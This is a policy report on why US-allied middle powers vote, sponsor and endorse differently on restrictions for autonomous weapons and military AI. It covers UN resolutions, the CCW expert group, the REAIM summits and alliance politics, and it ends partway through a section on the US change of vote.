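# Why allied middle powers take the positions they do on military AI restrictions

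## The countries, the forums and the rules under discussion

Governments have argued for more than a decade over how far to restrict artificial intelligence in war. They began with autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a further human command, and since 2023 they have widened the talks to military AI in general. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty. Smaller states have done much of the drafting and organising of talks, and several of them rely on the United States for their defence. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, and the Netherlands and South Korea started the main series of summits on military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) traces the history of both the summits and the UN talks.

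These allies disagree. At a UN conference in November 2026, Belgium was one of seven states leading the push for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months earlier Türkiye, a member of the same alliance, had told the expert group that its work should not become a step towards one, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The question is why countries with the same protector take such different positions.

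### The countries

An allied middle power is a state with moderate influence in world politics that has no nuclear weapons and relies on a treaty with the United States for its defence. "Middle power" alone is a loose label. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, applies it to both the Netherlands and South Korea, though only South Korea has a hostile army on its border.

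This report examines nine countries. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Türkiye belong to NATO, while Australia, Japan and South Korea have Pacific security treaties with the United States. The US promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary, known as extended deterrence or the nuclear umbrella, covers all nine.

Britain and France are US allies too, but they have nuclear weapons of their own and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. They can refuse Washington at less risk, so they are useful mainly as a check. If France and the Netherlands take the same position on the same text, reliance on the American umbrella cannot be the whole reason for the Dutch position. (The check is cleaner with France, since British submarines carry American-made missiles.)

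Nuclear weapons also give Britain and France an interest that the nine lack. In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which states monitor nuclear weapons and order their use. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. This single vote, on the subject where a nuclear power has most to protect, is weak evidence of British or French views on the rest of military AI. Both countries co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea brought to the UN the same year.

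### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, emphasises timing. After a person switches the weapon on, it applies force for some period in response to what its sensors detect, without anyone deciding on the individual strike.

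A missile defence battery in automatic mode detects an incoming missile and fires before an operator could react. Landmines are much cruder, but *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts them among the weapons that have had rudimentary autonomous functions for decades. Whether "killer robots" already exist therefore depends on the definition. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* reserves the term for a weapon that processes sensor data to select a target, and when and where to strike it, without human approval. The campaign knew of no verified use of such a weapon.

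Target-recommendation software, which armed forces have used in Gaza and Ukraine, sorts intelligence and sensor data and proposes targets. A person accepts or rejects each proposal, and a separate order launches the weapon. That decision may mean little if the officer has only seconds to make it or has fallen into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. States told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that shorter time for targeting decisions was among their main worries about military AI.

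The distinction also separates the diplomatic forums. The expert group in Geneva deals only with weapons, while the UN resolutions on military AI and the summits also cover decision-support software. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives a fair idea of the range of uses under discussion there, which includes cyber operations, logistics and surveillance. A government can therefore be very active on "military AI" without committing itself to anything on autonomous weapons.

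Even members of the expert group have disagreed about the definition. Japan, India and Singapore wanted it to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because leaving out identification might include guided missiles. Most others, including Britain, replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it and that the extra word could narrow the talks too far. Bruun and colleagues interpret this as a dispute over interests, in which each state was trying to settle in advance which of its weapons a future agreement would affect.

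The wording that the group reached in September 2026 defines a system by what it can do, In den Bosch explained, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between personnel choosing a particular enemy formation and sending a weapon against it, and personnel giving the weapon a class of targets and leaving it to find its own. The second arrangement does not take a system outside the definition.

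### Four kinds of rule

Some governments and institutions want a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on weapons that take human life without human oversight (Onmanorama, 2025). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people. It would prohibit a drone that hunts infantry but not missile defence. The ICRC argues that it is hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk.

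The two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, has the widest support. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, shows what that could look like. It would prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. For all others, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, ensure that people can switch the system off in time, and keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

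A third camp wants to restate existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct a weapons review, which checks whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Russia told the other parties in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for going further. The United States has argued that human judgement and control are good guidance for obeying the law but not legal requirements.

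Restatement and the two-tier approach overlap, which causes a lot of confusion. A first tier made up of weapons that are already unlawful adds no new prohibition. The ICRC saw this in the 2026 draft and asked for two additions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. One was the ban on targeting people. The other would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in ordinary use by the time a weapon finds it.

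Türkiye accepted the same draft on the opposite understanding. Its delegate said for the record that every "must" in the text reflected obligations a state already had. So a government's support for a two-tier approach does not show whether it wants any new prohibition, or whether it wants the result in a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations.

Voluntary principles create no legal duties. They usually cover more military uses of AI than the treaty proposals do, including software that does not fire weapons.

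### How each forum decides

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, is a framework treaty to which its 128 parties add protocols on particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The group's mandate, reproduced in the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed states that want a treaty to work on the same text as states that do not.

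The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. A few days later, at the preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. That November, the conference gave the group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) attributes this wording to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate".

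The CCW decides by consensus, so there is no voting record. A state that stays silent may be content, or it may expect another state to object. Evidence of what a government wants has to come from its working papers, its joint statements and the understandings it reads into the record, as Türkiye did.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, with one vote per member. Resolutions on weapons go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament, usually in October and November, and then to the full Assembly. They are not binding, but they can start a process. In 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI, and in 2025 it called three days of talks in Geneva. The talks took place in June 2026 and, according to Klare (2026), the United States stayed away.

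The Assembly could also open treaty negotiations, which no single state could block. A group of states could do the same outside the UN, as groups did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Either kind of treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might well stay out. Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, probably partly for that reason, and many were also waiting to see what the expert group would produce.

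REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, brought governments together with companies, academics and civil society groups in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Ministers settle a text at the end of each summit, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. Because the text is non-binding and no state can veto it, the main measure of success is how many states endorse it. At A Coruña, 85 states attended and about 40 endorsed the text. The United States and China did not endorse it.

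### The US Political Declaration of 2023

The Biden administration published its own voluntary text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as the Hague summit closed, and 45 countries joined that November. Wang, reporting the launch, named Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among them. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

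The Declaration consists of ten measures, nearly all phrased as things states "should" do. They should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel against automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Declaration prohibits no weapon. Endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration sets no deadline or reporting format and provides for no inspections. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, treats endorsement as more than a diplomatic gesture, because a state also takes on the work of getting its defence organisations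 to adopt the principles. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many states have done that work.

The states that endorsed the Declaration held one plenary, in March 2024, and planned three working groups, with Canada among the chairs. Just Security reports that this process stopped with the change of US administration in 2025. Later that year the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI, which it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution risked a global regime with central control over the technology. The Declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so the endorsements formally remain as statements of intent.

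Given that history, an ally's endorsement now is better evidence of what it wants than an endorsement in 2023 was. Allies that signed in 2023 were agreeing with the United States, their protector, so loyalty and conviction would explain their signatures equally well. Backing similar principles now means disagreeing with the United States.

### A ladder of commitment

Governments express support in ways that cost them very different amounts. From the cheapest to the dearest, roughly:

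1. A government endorses a non-binding text, such as the Political Declaration or a REAIM document.
2. It votes yes on a General Assembly resolution. Its choice goes on the public record, though it may be one of more than 160 states voting the same way.
3. It co-sponsors the resolution, as Canada and Poland did with the Dutch and South Korean text on military AI in 2025. Its name is then on the proposal before anyone knows the result.
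4. It calls for negotiations. Norway and Belgium did so in September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.
5. It proposes treaty text. Fourteen CCW parties submitted a complete draft protocol in 2023. The Philippines, which also has a defence treaty with the United States, was one of them.
6. It binds its own forces. The US Department of Defense did this with Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in January 2023, which Sari (2026) compares with the wording of the expert group's chair.

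The order is only approximate, since the content of a text matters as much as what a government does with it. Co-sponsoring a resolution that convenes three days of talks may be politically easier than voting for one that demands a treaty. The fourth step is especially easy to overrate. The 42 states did not specify whether the instrument they had in mind should be legally binding, and the figure of 98 that Stop Killer Robots published during the November 2026 conference includes both states that support a binding instrument and states that are only open to negotiating one.

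The sixth step does not require the other five. The United States had written rules for its own forces while opposing a treaty that would have made such rules an international obligation. A directive can immediately change what an army does, but the government that issued it, or the next one, can rewrite it without anyone else's agreement.

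## How allied middle powers have voted, signed and spoken

The First Committee has voted on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it also voted on a second resolution, about military AI in general. Three REAIM summits have each produced a text for governments to endorse. The UN publishes votes and sponsors by name, so for much of this period readers can see what each of the nine countries did.

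### Four votes on autonomous weapons

The first resolution came in November 2023, a year after 70 states made a joint statement in the same committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The committee approved the resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. Türkiye abstained, along with China, Iran, Israel and four others. None of the other eight countries in this report voted against or abstained.

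The United States voted yes, but its delegate said it would not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the central role of the CCW expert group. An ally that voted yes in 2023 was therefore voting with its protector, on a text that committed states to no more than submitting their views. The full Assembly then adopted the text as resolution 78/241.

The 2024 resolution (79/62) went a little further, scheduling two days of consultations in New York in 2025 that were open to every UN member, not only the CCW's parties. The committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Austria tabled the text, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) lists 26 co-sponsors, of which Belgium, Croatia and Norway were the only NATO members. The campaign also complained that a small number of heavily armed states had forced the sponsors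 to narrow the text before the vote, so the total shows support only for the narrower version.

In 2024 the Assembly only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument. A year later, in resolution 80/57, it noted them again and also called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The First Committee vote on 6 November was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted. Australia, Belgium, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea voted in favour. The United States this time voted against, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Poland and Türkiye abstained.

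The full Assembly repeated the vote on 1 December and adopted the resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Poland and Türkiye abstained again, and Burundi was the only new opponent, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Belgium was one of eleven main sponsors in 2025 and the only NATO member among all 31 sponsors. Norway was no longer a sponsor, but this is weak evidence that its position had changed. It voted for every part of the text, and two months earlier it had joined the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate. States can also drop off a sponsor list for mundane reasons.

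The Philippines, also an American treaty ally, sponsored the text in both years. An alliance with Washington therefore does not rule out sponsorship, although very few of Washington's closest military partners have been sponsors.

In the draft put to a vote on 29 October 2026, the Assembly used the strongest wording so far, urging the CCW's parties to move from discussion to negotiating an instrument. It passed by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). None of the nine countries voted against it; the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

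Two of them also supported negotiations in the committee that month. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", which combines the two-tier approach with a demand for talks. Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would badly damage confidence in the CCW. The resolution called only for "an instrument", and the CCW conference that followed in November also left open whether future rules would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

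### What the totals can and cannot show

The yes votes in committee over the four years were 164, 161, 156 and 163. These totals probably don't show a trend, because a difference of ten votes can come entirely from which delegations were present. Between the committee vote in November 2025 and the Assembly vote in December, the yes total rose by eight because more delegations were present, while the list of dissenters hardly changed. Two years earlier, the total fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) gives the 152 figure and reports 166 yes votes in the Assembly in 2024.

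The content of the resolutions changed from a request for opinions in 2023 to a call for negotiations in 2026. Support held up as the request grew, which is some evidence that governments had become used to the idea. The sponsors also drafted carefully to keep that support, which partly explains the size of the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) notes that the 2025 text dropped the previous year's open consultations and only encouraged "further exchanges".

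### Eleven paragraphs

The paragraph votes of 2025 show much more about the allies' positions than the totals do. A UN delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, which lets other states support a resolution while objecting to that paragraph. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, records in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) that the United States, Iran and Russia asked for such votes on the autonomous weapons text. The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, and the nine countries fell into four groups.

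Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway voted for all eleven. So did Britain and France.

Japan and South Korea each voted for nine paragraphs and abstained on the same two, the introductory paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument and the request to complete the draft elements with a view to future negotiations. Both then voted for the resolution as a whole. They accepted the language on concern, further discussion and the expert group's work, but held back where the text pointed towards a treaty. The United States voted against both of the paragraphs on which they abstained, which left Japan and South Korea between Washington and the majority.

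Poland's votes are harder to interpret. It abstained on the resolution as a whole and on four paragraphs, including the one about a binding instrument. But it voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, on which Japan and South Korea abstained, so the prospect of negotiating in the CCW does not fully explain its abstentions.

Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs. The United States opposed the resolution but voted for seven of the paragraphs, so on those seven Türkiye was further from the majority than its protector was. Türkiye had also abstained in 2023, when the United States voted yes. Its position stayed the same while the American one changed, which counts against the idea that Türkiye follows the United States on this subject.

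Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons, supported the two paragraphs on which Japan and South Korea abstained. But so did Australia, Canada and the Netherlands, which have none of their own. Dependence on the American nuclear umbrella does not by itself explain why some of these countries supported the paragraphs and others abstained.

### The wider resolution on military AI

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239, and the United States voted in favour. The two countries introduced a successor in 2025, and the United States voted against it.

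Few allies of the United States voted with it. The committee approved the 2025 text by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN record, though *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166 votes in favor. The Assembly's vote in December was 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no.

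The list of sponsors is more striking than the vote. All nine countries were among the resolution's 64 sponsors. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the text and presented it on behalf of a group that included Australia, Belgium, Canada, Norway, Poland and Türkiye, and Japan joined later. Every NATO member except the United States sponsored the resolution, making it one of the clearest cases of allies publicly breaking with Washington as a bloc over military technology.

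The allies gave up little by sponsoring the text. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Introducing the text, the Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The sponsors accepted no limits on their own forces and did not promise to negotiate any. Washington had objected, but it seemed unlikely to punish thirty allies over a meeting.

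The committee voted on the two resolutions of 2025 on the same day. The military AI text received 163 votes in favour and the autonomous weapons text 156, but the first had 64 sponsors and the second had 31. All nine countries sponsored the military AI text, and only one of them sponsored the autonomous weapons text. Poland and Türkiye sponsored the military AI text and abstained on the other. Both were evidently willing to discuss the responsible use of AI in war but reluctant to endorse a text that singled out a class of weapons.

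Part of the gap may also come from which countries led each resolution. The Netherlands is an ally of every European state in NATO, and South Korea is a close partner of several of them, whereas Austria, which led the other resolution, belongs to no military alliance. Diplomats sometimes sponsor texts as a favour to friends, but the record doesn't show how much this mattered here.

A third resolution that year, on AI in nuclear command, drew 44 abstentions in the Assembly and far less support than either of these.

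### The three REAIM texts

Some governments add their names weeks after a summit, so every count of endorsements depends on its date.

More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from the 2023 summit in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither power endorsed the third text, "Pathways to Action", from A Coruña in February 2026. According to RSIS, this had not happened before.

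On the closing day, 35 of the 85 countries present had signed (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). By late February 40 had signed, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page lists 45, including Australia, Belgium, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Türkiye. Poland is the only one of the nine not listed.

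The document's 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and cover risk assessment, testing and the training of personnel. States are to share information on how they oversee these systems "where consistent with national security", which is broad enough to justify most refusals. The document omits three proposals from the summits' own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

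Even so, support fell by about a quarter from Seoul, and explanations vary. Delegates and other attendees told Waldersee that some countries were hesitant to sign joint texts because relations between the United States and its European allies were strained and their future was uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. It rejects the suggestion that the UN resolutions had drawn attention away from the summits, noting that the same two countries were behind both.

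The delegates' explanation deserves some caution because they were unnamed and were describing other governments' motives. No government has publicly given this reason for its own decision.

Of the 64 states that sponsored the UN resolution on military AI in November 2025, 23 do not appear on the Spanish list. Seven of them are NATO members: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. The United States already opposed the UN text when these seven sponsored it, so American disapproval cannot by itself explain why they held back three months later. The transatlantic quarrel may have influenced them, since RSIS notes that it had worsened over Greenland in the weeks before the summit. They may also have been deterred by the Spanish document itself, whose 20 principles would require more of a defence ministry than the UN resolution's three days of talks. Or some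 of them may have stayed away from A Coruña or not got round to signing.

Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are also among the 23, and uncertainty about NATO is unlikely to explain the choice any of them made. Transatlantic strain was probably only one cause of the low count.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. He thought that how fast Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. His government signed, although the same argument could just as easily lead a government to wait.

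### The nine countries side by side

The table covers the texts on which individual countries' choices can be compared. The votes are from the First Committee. The bottom three rows are for comparison.

| Country | Autonomous weapons, 2024: sponsor? | Autonomous weapons, 2025: whole text | Autonomous weapons, 2025: paragraph on future negotiations | Military AI, 2025: sponsor? | A Coruña text, 2026 |
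|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| Belgium | Yes | Yes, main sponsor | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| Japan | No | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Endorsed |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, co-leader | Endorsed |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| Poland | No | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Not endorsed |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Abstained | Yes, co-leader | Endorsed |
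| Türkiye | No | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Endorsed |
| *Britain* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| *France* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed |
| *United States* | No | Against | Against | No, voted against | Not endorsed |

The allies' support is broadest for the texts that commit them to the least, and American opposition did little to reduce it. The columns on military AI and A Coruña are nearly uniform, although the United States backed neither text. The allies differ in the columns on autonomous weapons, most sharply on paragraphs that mention negotiations.

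Fewer of the nine states have led efforts to restrict autonomous weapons than have supported them. Belgium is the only one that sponsored the autonomous weapons text in both 2024 and 2025, and it was among the seven states that pressed for a treaty mandate in autumn 2026. Norway comes next, having sponsored the text once and consistently spoken in favour of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft by August 2026.

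The Netherlands does not fit this pattern neatly. It has put most of its effort into non-binding texts, but it also chaired the expert group. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that when the group reached agreement in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced a step that his country had "helped shape". A chair who needs consensus cannot campaign openly for a treaty, so the Dutch record may understate the government's support for one.

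South Korea shows most clearly where most of these governments draw the line. On 6 November 2025 it led a resolution on military AI that the United States voted against. In voting on autonomous weapons the same day, it abstained on the two paragraphs that pointed towards a treaty.

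## How dependence on the United States shapes a position

Any explanation of an ally's position on military AI has to identify what the ally fears losing and which rules would put that at risk. The simplest explanation, that a protected state does what its protector wants, does not fit South Korea's two votes of 6 November 2025.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The usual starting point is *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. He argued that a state in an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that its partner changes sides, cancels the treaty or fails to help in a war. Entrapment means that its partner pulls it into a war over interests it does not share. Easing one fear tends to make the other worse. If the state shows great loyalty, its partner is less likely to desert it but more likely to take risks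 and expect its support. If it keeps its distance, it can stay out of its partner's wars, but the partner has more reason to doubt the value of the alliance.

The state that depends more on an alliance usually has more to fear from abandonment, so it gives way more often. Snyder thought the European allies of his day were a partial exception, because the United States would defend Western Europe for its own reasons and they were therefore freer to worry about entrapment. Since the quarrel over Greenland, European governments can count less on the United States to defend them.

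Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment push allies toward opposite positions on military AI restrictions. An ally that fears abandonment will avoid rules that make it harder for the United States to work with. An ally that fears entrapment has a reason to want such rules, because an AI system that misreads a radar screen could start a war that the ally would then have to join. Dependence therefore predicts caution about restrictions only where the fear of abandonment is stronger.

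### How a rule for one ally causes trouble for both

Interoperability is the ability of allied forces to fight together using shared equipment, data and procedures. If an ally joins a treaty that bans a class of autonomous weapons and the United States does not, American forces may keep using those weapons, lawfully in their own view, in operations with that ally.

If an ally joins a treaty restricting autonomous weapons and the United States does not, the most obvious difficulty is the ally's own equipment. The treaty may prohibit a mode built into the American air defence systems or drones it has bought, and a later software update could make a lawful system unlawful. Allies also help each other in ways that are hard to separate from the attack itself. One may refuel the other's aircraft, host its base, or pass on the radar track that an autonomous weapon uses to find its target. Officers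 of one country also take orders from officers of another. In a war on the Korean peninsula, an American general would command South Korean as well as American troops, so if South Korea had joined the treaty, its soldiers could receive lawful American orders that they could not lawfully carry out.

If the United States stayed out of a treaty on military AI, general international law would not prohibit most of the help that allies inside the treaty give it. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another only if the other is breaking international law, and a state that never joined a treaty does not break it. Weapons treaties usually go further by forbidding their members to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, and this clause worries lawyers in allied defence ministries.

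An ally that does not refuse the rule altogether can ask for an exemption for joint operations. It can press for a non-binding text, which creates no offence that a soldier could be charged with. Or it can insist on negotiating only in a forum that requires US agreement, which in practice means the CCW.

If allies simply defer to Washington, they would change sides when it does, whatever the text contains. If they are instead protecting practical cooperation and the nuclear umbrella, they would resist texts that affect either one and feel free to ignore American objections to other texts.

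### Two earlier treaties

Allies have used an exemption for joint operations with non-members before. In 2008 a group of states led by Norway agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, without the United States. It bans members from using these weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and from helping anyone else use them. The 1997 anti-personnel mine treaty had included a similar ban on assistance, and Australia and Canada had each attached a statement that merely taking part in operations with a non-member's forces did not break it. In Dublin several allies wanted that assurance in the treaty itself.

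American allies that joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions got a provision, Article 21, that lets them keep fighting alongside the United States. Its third paragraph allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids. Under the fourth, a member still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly ask for their use where it alone controls the choice of weapon. A Canadian officer could therefore call for American air support and leave the choice of bomb to the Americans, but could not order a Canadian battery to fire a cluster shell. In return, members must tell their partners about their obligations and do their best to discourage them from using the weapons.

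Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about how much Article 21 permits. According to the *Cluster Munition Monitor*, an annual review by campaign groups, Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain hold that it can override the ban on assistance, while Belgium and Norway are among those that read it more narrowly. Canada's 2014 implementing law lets a Canadian commander direct an operation in which a non-member's forces may use cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, Canada's chief negotiator in Dublin, resigned from the foreign ministry over the government's approach.

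Six of the nine countries in this report joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has a clause allowing members to take part in military operations with non-members such as the United States. The clause was not enough to bring in Poland, South Korea and Türkiye. It probably mattered most to Australia, Canada and Japan. Belgium had passed its own ban two years before the convention was adopted in Dublin and would very likely have joined without the clause.

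An equivalent clause for autonomous weapons would be harder to write because autonomy may be a function inside an air defence network that several countries run together. No one could then say that the choice of weapon belonged to the Americans alone, as they can when an American aircraft drops a cluster bomb.

Such a clause could not have brought allies into the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty bans its members from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from encouraging anyone else to do so, but extended deterrence is an American threat to use them on the ally's behalf. None of the nine has joined, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, voted against the treaty. By 10 October 2025, 74 states were parties and 95 had signed, according to the United Nations.

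Japan does not mention the alliance when it explains why it has stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Japanese delegate calls the treaty a possible "final passage" to a world without nuclear weapons, and then says that changing reality requires engagement with the states that have them. That may well be sincere, but a government would also say it if it did not want to discuss its reliance on American weapons in the year of Hiroshima's 80th anniversary.

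Allies also have a precedent for adopting a nuclear rule that the United States finds unacceptable. New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports in the mid-1980s, and in 1986 the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand. No ally has faced a comparable penalty for its position on conventional weapons or AI.

### Writing with Washington and writing alone

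In December 2021 the United States told the CCW's expert group that it opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Three months later Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States jointly submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It listed existing legal principles and suggested how armed forces could follow them.

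In 2023 the same six countries submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and Poland signed the revised version. The paper followed the structure of a two-tier treaty, but its first tier covered only weapons that humanitarian law already forbids.

Some co-signatories had been more ambitious on their own, most clearly Canada. In December 2019 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, included work towards an international ban on fully autonomous weapons in his written instructions to his foreign minister. Neither joint paper proposed a ban. Japan had told the expert group that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the joint papers contain no similar statement about the signatories' own forces. South Korea, in an early statement to the CCW, had said that it was wary of weapons that removed meaningful human control, citing malfunction and gaps in accountability,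 though it also warned against holding back civilian robotics. Australia's national papers are the closest to the joint ones, and both rely on weapons reviews.

Canada is a plausible case of a government that lowered its ambitions because it worked with Washington, but there are other explanations. A mandate letter is a political promise, and the officials who negotiate in Geneva may never have made it their policy. Any text with six authors will also tend towards what the least ambitious of them can accept, and Britain opposed a new treaty as well.

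Allies may also have influenced the United States. It had asked for a code of conduct in 2021, and they may have helped move it towards a draft that went further by setting out prohibitions in the form of articles. The papers do not show whether the United States or its allies gave way.

In July 2022 the Netherlands and Norway joined Finland, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden in a two-tier proposal that would have ruled out weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The Netherlands and Norway rely on the same American security guarantee as Canada, so dependence cannot explain why they drafted their proposal with other European states while Canada drafted its own with the United States.

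Signing the 2023 draft with the United States did not determine how a government voted later. Of the five allied middle powers that signed it, Australia and Canada supported all of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, while Japan, Poland and South Korea withheld support from parts of it. With only five countries, this is weak evidence at most.

### When the United States changed its vote

The Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI is a good test of whether allies defer to the United States, because the American vote changed from yes in 2024 to no in 2025 while the text changed much less. Klare reports that the American delegation warned in 2025 of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". He connects this to President Trump's stated aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI. The delegation was objecting to the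 whole project, so the sponsors could not have satisfied it by changing a few words.

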